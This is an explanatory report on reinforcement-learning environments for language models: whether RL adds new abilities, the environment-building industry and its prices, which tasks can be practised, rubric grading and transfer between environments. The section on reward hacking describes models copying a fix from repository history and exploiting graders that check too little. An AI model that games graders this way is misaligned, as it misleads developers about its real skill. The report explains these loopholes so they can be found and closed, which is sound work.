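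As expected, actual training runs have improved models mainly at the kinds of tasks they were trained on. DeepSeek's purely reinforcement-trained model excelled at mathematics and code but was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributed to the narrow focus of the training. The model also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. To make a usable product, the company added supervised examples of other kinds of work, rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward for keeping to one language. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one environment and tested them in others, and likewise found much larger gains in the training environment than in the others.

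### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about what a model gains, even on the tasks it was trained on. It may learn to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. This matters for claims of general intelligence because, if reinforcement learning only improves reliability, pretraining sets the limits of a model's ability and adding environments cannot extend them.

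The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises its chance on the first problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

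Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) solved more when given many. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts per problem. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained counterparts could.

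A model that gets hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in one set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 questions, the base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. They also found that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems the model could solve. Their conclusion therefore concerns reinforcement learning as developers practised it at the time, and they suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might change the result.

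Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partially supports this view. In its experiments, much of the benefit of a short run came from learning to put answers in the required format. When training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even under marking that ignored format, so the model was reasoning better. But a separate check supports Yue and colleagues. It looked at 29 problems that a model failed before training and solved afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

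Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to the measure itself in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. A training run typically uses eight rollouts per problem. If one of them succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is effectively 100%. Further training on the problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. In one of their runs, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

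A fall in the total can therefore hide real gains. Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes among the eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, but a method that gives wrong answers a negative reward can still steer the model away from those answers. Chen and colleagues understate what the model could gain from problems that do produce a success. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% will sometimes produce one among eight rollouts, yet its pass@256 is only about 72%, so training on it could still help. The tracking results don't depend on this point, and they are good evidence that reinforcement learning makes some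 problems solvable and others unsolvable.

The other possibility, interaction with an environment, is closer to how developers now train agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model could not, and failed one that the base model could solve. The result was the same on 100 questions that needed two independent searches. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, each model solved three that the other could not.

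Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on tool use expands what an agent can do. The changes they measured are small, and the mathematics result shows that a few problems can move between solved and unsolved by chance. Across both kinds of search question, the model gained the ability to solve ten questions and lost it on two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the effect is probably real but modest. Supervised training on the same 200 problems produced a net loss of four on the sequential questions. Because both models practised on the same material, this suggests that the agent's own trial and error made the difference.

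In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model with a version trained on mathematics. The training raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These insertions made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

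Some of the improvement was superficial. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of it by itself. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at fixed points in the base model's answers, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when to stop and check, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

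With 256 attempts, the base and trained models tied at about 61%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices were evidently more useful than its own pass@256 indicated. Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that reinforcement learning created lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

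The two sides are closer than they appear, because on a long task better reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of which must go right, and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 4.5 million attempts, so no practical test would show that it can. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed about one time in five, without having learned any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving simple sub-tasks and combining them. Lambert suspects that commercial agents work in much the same way. He reads OpenAI's description of Deep Research, a product that writes long reports from web sources, to mean that the model was trained on browsing and tool use, and that the long behaviour was assembled afterwards from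 these more reliable parts.

On present evidence, short training runs on mathematics mostly make existing abilities more reliable. The evidence for new abilities is stronger on tasks that require many dependent steps. All of these experiments used small open models, with at most 32 billion weights, and none used the range of environments behind a model like Astra. Whether an ability is new or just more reliable matters less to a customer than to a theorist, because someone filing a tax return wants the first attempt to be correct and has no grader to find the one correct return among 256 attempts.

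### How much can a model learn from a reward?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

The estimate is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. In pretraining, each token can supply at most around 16 bits, enough to pick one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. A model that has already learned a lot can get most of that information from context, so Ord puts the new information at about three bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model must write a whole rollout to receive at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for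 a reasoning problem, which might take 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token for a long software task, which might take a million.

The pass-or-fail result of a rollout carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, it carries a little under half a bit on average. At 0.1%, it carries about a hundredth of a bit, because failure was almost certain. Low success rates also leave GRPO with groups in which every reward is zero.

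Ord lists several reasons for caution. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may use one source of information better than another. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a program works is nearly always useful, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of careless internet comments. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests another reason why a small amount of information might have a large effect. If most of the improvement comes from a few choices among continuations that the model can already write, training needs to supply far less information than if it had to build the skill from nothing.

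Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning succeeds by teaching narrow skills in great depth. He recalls that DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at individual Atari games, but that training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, so each new model had abilities that surprised its makers. He expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, with benchmark gains concentrated in the areas they select. The bit count alone cannot establish his hypothesis, since a single bit could in principle improve a habit that the model uses everywhere.

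A possible reply is that small updates at least leave the breadth of pretraining intact. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured what concerned Ord, though they were not writing about him. They trained a small model separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. The supervised updates were more than 200 times larger than the GRPO updates. Updates for different tasks overlapped substantially under supervised fine-tuning but hardly at all under GRPO, where they were nearly at right angles to each other.

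Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to two features of the method. First, GRPO's scores add up to zero within each group, so whatever the rollouts have in common cancels out of the update and only the differences between better and worse attempts remain. Second, the model generates the rollouts itself, so training adjusts behaviour it already shows, whereas supervised examples can be far from anything it would have written. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 result, "RL's Razor", that under certain conditions this kind of training settles on the successful behaviour closest to the model's original behaviour.

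The effects on performance were consistent with this. Supervised training on one subject raised the score in that subject by an average of 4.0 points and lowered scores in the others by 5.1. GRPO raised the score in the trained subject by 6.8 points and scores in the others by 2.3. Training on the subjects one after another lowered the logic score from 31% to 9% with supervised training and raised it to 43% with GRPO.

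The gains on untrained subjects are harder to explain than the absence of losses. Under the dot-product account, updates at right angles should barely affect one another, but training on mathematics raised the science score by 7.6 points. All four subjects have definite answers that the model reaches by reasoning at length, so a better general approach to such questions could explain the gain. The experiment does not test whether the model would also get better at writing a letter or advising a client.

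Zhu and colleagues' results are reassuring for anyone who fears that reinforcement learning will erase what a model learned in pretraining. Ord's concern, however, is that skills outside the training set will stay roughly where pretraining left them while the trained ones improve rapidly. This could happen even if a model kept all its old abilities.

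## Which tasks get an environment, and which are hard to turn into one?

If skills outside the training set stay roughly at their pretraining level, a model's strengths depend on which tasks its developer has turned into environments. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Many tasks meet only one of these conditions. Few people would pay for the answer to a school algebra problem, though it is easy to mark. Winning a lawsuit is very valuable, but a model can hardly practise it.

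### From mathematics to office work

Developers started with mathematics and coding. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no simulated software, and programmers already write tests that can serve as graders. By the time of Barber and Denain's interviews, one participant thought that mathematics "might be shrinking", and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do less to improve other abilities. Coding was still in heavy demand, and the tasks were becoming more like a programmer's job. Newer environments include the issue tracker, code-sharing site and editor that a software team would use, as well as the repository.

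The interviewees expected rapid growth in enterprise workflows, routine office tasks in business software such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating a customer's record. Companies pay many people to do this work. The software also stores the result, so a grader can check whether the expense report shows the right amount. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) also describes environments for chip design, accounting and medical records, and reports rising spending on photography, music and design.

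### Who builds environments, and what they cost

Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 35 companies that sell environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Larger firms such as Mercor and Surge, which recruit professionals to produce training data, also sell environments. Software engineers build the simulated program, and an accountant, doctor or lawyer then writes the tasks, expected solutions and grading criteria. AI developers also build environments themselves, partly to avoid paying a supplier's margin and partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

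Barber and Denain collected the following prices. The figure for computing power is an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |
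| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 |

At these prices, a large developer can afford copies of websites. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought hundreds of them for ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. Even 500 would have cost about $10 million. Tasks cost more in total. A budget of $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, and training on them would take another $1.2 billion of computing power. A faulty task therefore wastes the computing power used to train on it as well as its purchase price.

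In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this possible spending with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Mercor, which supplies environments, passed $2 billion in annualised revenue in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts the figure at $3 billion by the end of October, almost four times what it was at the end of 2025. Mercor also sells many other kinds of expert work, so its revenue overstates what its customers spend on environments.

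Investors are also funding companies that build environments. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July from backers who included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October the training company micro1 announced that it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Anthropic had discussed spending about as much a year earlier.

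### Choosing tasks a model can learn from

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality. A supplier has to keep its contractors motivated and stop them from handing the work to a language model. One researcher at an AI laboratory complained that people use AI to generate copies of websites, and that the copies are too buggy to use.

A task also has to be the right difficulty. Under GRPO, a task adds nothing to the update if every rollout fails, so buyers commonly want the current model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible. To rule that out, a second expert has to solve it without seeing the answer. Some developers keep a few tasks that the model never solves, because it may become able to learn from them later in training. They may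 drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

Programs can do much of the selection of coding tasks. SWE-rebench, a collection that Kourabi and Patel describe, started with about 450,000 code changes from public projects. Automatic filters and test runs reduced these to 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in twenty. Office work has no comparable public archive, because companies rarely publish their expense claims or customer records. This is presumably why micro1 is prepared to pay so much for company data.

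### A set that grows between releases

The set of tasks a model trains on is fixed during a training run but grows between releases. During a run, the developer can change how often each task comes up and retire those the model has mastered, but the model will not practise any kind of work for which nobody has built a task. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy a copied website once and reuse it for later models. Developers also feed rollouts from earlier runs into "mid-training", a further round of text prediction before reinforcement learning.

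Customers strongly influence what developers add. Companies such as Cursor can turn records of how people use their products into training tasks. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnerships with the shopping and payment companies Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners often help create environments or tasks. Kourabi and Patel expect these choices to make models less alike. They argue that if OpenAI and Google DeepMind train on different scientific experiments, the resulting models will suit different uses.

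When OpenAI launched Astra, it credited the model's professional skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments". "Environments" probably means workplaces here rather than reinforcement-learning environments, but either way OpenAI made professional work one of its training priorities. In the same passage, OpenAI promises better documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Kourabi and Patel had argued in January that when companies advertise improvements of this kind, the gains come directly from additional reinforcement learning.

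The launch scores partly fit that explanation. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, up from 18.1% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. But the score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles with no obvious connection to office work, rose from 17.8% to 99.9%. OpenAI also changed how it pretrained the model, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the targeted training from the rest.

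### What makes a task trainable?

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named three conditions an environment must meet for a model to practise a task. It must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each attempt.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) argued that people underrate the first two. He wrote that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. He thinks current models need this because they learn much less from each attempt than people do.

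Coding tasks are ideal for turning into environments. A developer can put a repository with a missing feature into a container, which is a sealed package holding a program and everything it needs to run. The developer can then make a thousand copies and have an agent work in each one at the same time. All the agents start from the same state, so differences in reward mostly reflect what they did.

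Shopping on a live website is just as easy to check, since the order either went through or did not. But a thousand agents cannot practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Kourabi and Patel point out that Amazon has a commercial reason to do so, because people who send an agent to shop do not see the advertisements. Even a shop that allowed the agents would be a poor place to practise, since every completed order would cost money and change the stock.

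A court case also ends in a clear result, but only after months or years. Nobody can hold the same trial a thousand times with a different opening statement to find out which argument made the difference. By Ord's measure, a verdict would give the model at most one bit of information. Building a business has the same drawbacks, and the market changes in the meantime, so a second attempt would face different customers and competitors. Patel adds profitable trading and winning elections to the list. AI developers are betting that a model trained on enough tasks it can practise will also succeed at these.

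The grindability of scientific experiments depends partly on price. Kourabi and Patel report that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, whereas a developer can run and grade 64 attempts at a coding task for a trivial sum. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts at one experimental task would cost $64,000. Companies are still trying to turn experiments into environments. Periodic Labs, for example, plans to test a model's ideas in increasingly realistic simulators before running the physical experiment.

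Real use can supply the repetition too, if the same small task comes up often enough. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits as a programmer types, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. Patel notes that every request trains the model towards the same objective. Lawyers' and founders' problems differ from one client or company to the next, and none recurs nearly as often.

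Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, is more optimistic. He wrote in July that a model can now learn "almost any task that can be clearly defined and scored", and that there are too few places to practise, SiliconANGLE reported. Foody was announcing the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up whose staff had copied hundreds of business applications in two years, so he has a commercial interest in this view. He and Patel agree that copied software will help with office work. But Patel's argument implies that a model could not practise a trial, even though a trial can be clearly defined and scored.

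### Has computer use caught up?

Patel's main evidence was that computer use had improved much more slowly than coding and mathematics, even though its results are easy to check. He mentioned other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the memory that video takes up. He also predicted rapid progress once AI could write faithful copies of applications.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark from the same month, can be used to test the claim. It contains 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim back an employee's travel expenses. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and takes the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email may change the requirements while the agent works, and the agent should ask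 the user about any inconsistencies.

The agents worked on real desktop software and on the testers' copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. A grader then checked the final state of the files and websites against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Epoch AI explains that the full-completion score counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes.

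The June results supported Patel's view. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Later models did better, as the table shows. "Offline" in the table refers to a subset of tasks that work without internet access.

| Model | Tested by | Tasks | Partial score | Fully completed |
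|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | full set | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | full set | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | offline | 65.7% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | benchmark's creators, cited by OpenAI | offline | 70.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | offline | 72.6% | not given |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest because the August release changed both the tasks and the grading, according to Steel.dev, which collects published scores. Sol scored 62.6% at its own launch and 65.7% on the offline tasks, so the different conditions may account for about three points. That would still leave a rise of roughly 20 points between GPT-5.5 and Astra, two OpenAI models tested less than three months apart. Astra was also faster than Sol, taking about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation compared with 75. By September, computer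 use was no longer improving slowly. It is harder to judge whether it had caught up with coding, because the scores depend on how difficult the designers made each benchmark.

Partial scores make the agents look more dependable than they are. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard on its page *OSWorld 2.0*. Runs there with partial scores between 68% and 74% fully completed only 31% to 39% of the tasks. If Astra is similar, it left at least one error in more than half of the workflows. An expense claim with one wrong amount can pass most of its checkpoints and still be rejected by the accounts department.

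The improvement fits Patel's prediction about copied applications, which suppliers were producing in large numbers by then. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much of Astra's training used such copies, and better coding may have contributed. On the benchmark, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, file operations and direct connections to programs, so it often didn't use the screen.

The benchmark also cannot measure how well an agent handles the live web. XLANG Lab used copies of websites because real ones change their layouts, block automated visitors and cannot be reset to an earlier state. The same problems make real websites unsuitable for training. A benchmark needs tasks that testers can reset, repeat and score, so the work that is hardest to train on is usually also the hardest to test.

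### Can AI write the simulators?

Patel hopes that AI will build the copies, since rebuilding a whole application is also good coding practice. Models already do some of this work for coding environments. In SWE-rebench, a language model writes the instructions for installing each project. A related collection, SWE-smith, uses a model to add bugs to working code and includes only those that break at least one existing test.

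XLANG Lab had less success when it asked a language model to propose computer tasks. The proposals included unrealistic files and combined unrelated operations. They also left out other valid ways to solve the task, which made the scoring easier to exploit. Trained annotators ended up designing about 90% of the benchmark.

Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model would practise in a simulation of a situation it has met at work. He cites EfficientZero, a program that played dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. After each had spent two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it could probably beat a novice human. But an Atari game has a small set of fixed rules, and Patel accepts that the wider world is much harder to simulate. A simulated courtroom would contain only the simulator's assumptions about judges and juries, so a model that practised there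 would learn to persuade simulated judges and juries. Correcting those assumptions would require many real verdicts, the scarce data the simulator was meant to replace.

### Grading work without one right answer

A memo or a set of slides has many acceptable versions, so a grader cannot compare it with an answer key. The usual solution is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model or a person checks one by one. A rubric for a legal memo might give points for citing the relevant statute, addressing the other side's best argument and stating a clear conclusion. The total becomes the reward. Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most rubrics, though some start-ups are trying to generate them with models. A rubric can also give points for intermediate steps, which helps when a task is so long that a single reward at the end provides little guidance.

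XLANG Lab used model graders cautiously. They account for 11.53% of the total score and for no more than half of the points on any task. Each grader answers yes-or-no questions, and the developers accepted it only after it had consistently separated correct results from plausible wrong ones. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark with more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, combines fixed checks with model judges, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Both the checks and the judges compare the agent's work with a reference solution that the agent cannot see.

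Rubrics weaken Patel's argument about court cases, because they may make much of a lawyer's work trainable even if winning a case is not. A developer cannot repeat a trial, but a model can draft the same legal brief 64 times, and a grader can score every draft against a rubric written by lawyers. Snorkel AI lists a benchmark of legal workflows on which the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeds on the first attempt 46% of the time.

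The reward would still measure what the lawyers who wrote the rubric believe makes a good brief, not how the brief affects a judge. This matters little for citing the correct statute, which lawyers agree on, but more for business strategy, where experts disagree and a rubric would train the model to share its author's opinions.

### When a model learns the grader's flaw

Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high reward without doing what the task's designer intended. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In a coding task, the repository's history may still contain the programmers' later fix for the bug, and a model with access to that history can copy it. In XLANG Lab's computer-use example, an agent must find the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the places along the way, so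 the agent can get credit for a driving route.

If one rollout solves a coding task and another copies the answer, both receive the full reward, and GRPO makes both more likely. Copying works the same way on every task with an exposed history, while each real solution is different, so training can reinforce copying faster than any particular skill. The developer sees the average reward rise and may think the model has become better at programming, but the gain disappears when the model has to fix a bug that nobody has fixed before.

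A flawed grader can do the most damage on hard tasks, which developers add to extend a model's abilities. If the model cannot solve a task at all and one attempt copies the answer, training reinforces only that attempt.

Developers look for loopholes by reading rollouts and asking other models to attack the grader. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but preventing it remained a top priority. Stanciuc reports that Plato, a start-up that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, also checks how an agent reached its result and whether it followed the rules. Such checks can catch a copied answer, but strict ones can reject a sound method that the designer did not anticipate. XLANG Lab therefore looked for both loopholes and correct work that its graders had marked down.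 When it could not make the grading fair to every valid solution, it tightened the instructions or removed the task.

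## How far do skills learned in one environment carry over to others?

Even a flawless grader measures improvement only at the tasks a model practises. To find out whether the model has improved at anything else, researchers train it in one environment and compare its scores in others before and after. They call the change in those scores transfer. Transfer can be negative, meaning that practice at one kind of work has made the model worse at another.

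### Five environments tested against each other

Xi and colleagues ran this experiment in five text-based environments, using the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a request. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. It crafts items as in the game Minecraft in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves around a simple grid world picking up objects in BabyAI.

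Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate copy of the model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five. The table shows how the larger model's scores changed from the original. Bold marks the environment where each copy trained.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | |
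| WebShop | **+57.91** | +2.09 | +7.12 | −2.43 | +12.21 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.48 | **+14.93** | +1.62 | −9.81 | +13.33 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +9.71 | +1.00 | **+47.25** | +4.94 | +10.95 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +5.72 | −1.60 | +2.50 | **+65.44** | +5.91 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | −18.34 | −1.78 | +5.62 | +1.57 | **+21.79** | −3.23 |

On average, a copy gained 41.46 points where it trained and 3.44 points elsewhere, about a twelfth as much. These averages are (57.91 + 14.93 + 47.25 + 65.44 + 21.79) ÷ 5 and (4.75 + 5.91 + 6.65 + 3.13 − 3.23) ÷ 5. The smaller model gained about 51 points where it trained and 3.32 elsewhere.

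Fifteen of the 20 held-out results are positive, but most of the gain comes from one environment, BabyAI. Copies of the model trained in other environments improved on BabyAI by an average of 10.6 points. It needs little background knowledge, and the original model already scored 67 on it. The other 16 results show an average gain of only 1.65 points. The tests use 90 to 400 tasks per environment and the table has no margins of error, so changes of a point or two may be due to chance.

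Transfer to SearchQA was close to zero, and transfer to ALFWorld was slightly negative on average. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback. But they also classify TextCraft as strict and sparse, and training in other environments improved performance there. ALFWorld's error message may matter more. The environment returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so an agent that uses the wrong wording gets no hint about how to correct it.

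Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the larger model was trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Both sets of tasks used the same shop, actions and form of request, so nearly everything the model had learned still applied.

### When practice helps and when it harms

Training on SearchQA produced the largest gain in another environment, raising the WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. To see why, Xi and colleagues compared attempts at the same shopping task. The original model pasted the whole request into the search bar, got many irrelevant products and chose one from the wrong category. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right product from the results. It had learned to write a good search query, which is useful in both environments.

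Transfer in the opposite direction was weak, with WebShop training adding only 2.09 points on SearchQA. Under the dot-product account, a single small training step should transfer equally in both directions, so the imbalance must have built up over many steps. SearchQA often requires an agent to refine a failed query, and Xi and colleagues found that this habit was hard to learn in other environments. In one example, a copy trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search until it failed.

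The worst result came from training on BabyAI, which cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, while WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and could no longer work out valid actions by itself.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the smaller model, which practised with the same lists and still improved its WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. Researchers could test the explanation directly by removing the lists from BabyAI, repeating the training and checking whether the harm disappears. TextCraft also was the best training environment for the larger model's performance elsewhere (+6.65 points) but the worst for the smaller model's (−0.66). Developers therefore cannot assume that an environment that helped one model will help another.

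*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports a similar mixture of help and harm for a model with 4 billion weights in six social environments. Training in one of the two price-negotiation environments, Craigslist, raised the score in the other, Marketplace, from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Training in an environment called Calendar greatly lowered the scores in Craigslist and in a simulated job interview.

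### Training in more than one environment

If training in one environment taught a model general skills for working in environments, the model should do better in a second environment than a model that starts training there. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment until it stopped improving, then trained it in another, and repeated this for all 20 ordered pairs.

The agents kept most of what they had learned in their first environment. For example, the agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft lost only 0.18 points in WebShop. The average loss over all 20 pairs was about 2 points, and the largest was 9.25, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

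Xi and colleagues' detailed results are less favourable than their claim that these agents matched or exceeded single-environment training in their second environment. Only five of the 20 agents finished above the copy trained in that environment alone, and the average score was 2.3 points lower. Earlier practice therefore didn't raise final scores on average. It might have helped the agents reach those scores faster, but final scores don't measure that.

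The second stage could also undo transfer from the first. TextCraft training had raised the model's WebShop score to 38.30, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.00. The copy that had trained in WebShop itself kept its skill, still scoring 86.38 after BabyAI.

Training order affected scores in environments outside the pair. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than agents that trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that this order helped because it went from easy to hard, starting with BabyAI's detailed feedback and moving on to SearchQA's strict rules.

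They also trained one model on a random mixture of all five environments, which worked about as well as training on them one after another. This is useful for a developer who wants one model for several known jobs. But the model was trained on all five, so the experiment didn't measure how well its skills transfer to unfamiliar environments.

Training on a mixture of environments can also reduce performance. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) compared a model trained on a mixture with separate models trained in each environment. The model trained on the mixture performed 1.3% worse when the environments were text-based and 10.7% worse when the same tasks involved images. Computer use depends heavily on images of the screen, so results from text environments may understate how much computer-use tasks interfere with each other.

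### Is a realistic environment better practice?

Companies that sell environments often advertise their realism. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that realism was a poor predictor of transfer. The study used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle where the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck).

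All 12 held-out scores in this part of the study fell after training. The model's SciWorld score fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld, but only to 13.0% after training in Sokoban, even though ALFWorld looks like the best preparation for SciWorld because both involve moving and using objects in rooms. Sokoban "transfers better" only in the sense that it lowered the score less.

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the environments that could explain the differences. They measured information richness by the average number of characters in a state's description, and planning complexity by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting each failure as 50 steps, the maximum. The last column of the table averages the changes they report for the three other environments.

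| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change where trained | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The two environments that scored well on both measures, SciWorld and Sokoban, did the least harm, possibly because agents have to learn to pick out what matters in long descriptions and to plan for long tasks, and both skills are useful elsewhere. WebShop has long descriptions but shorter tasks, since the agent mostly checks products against a list of requirements. ALFWorld has much shorter descriptions.

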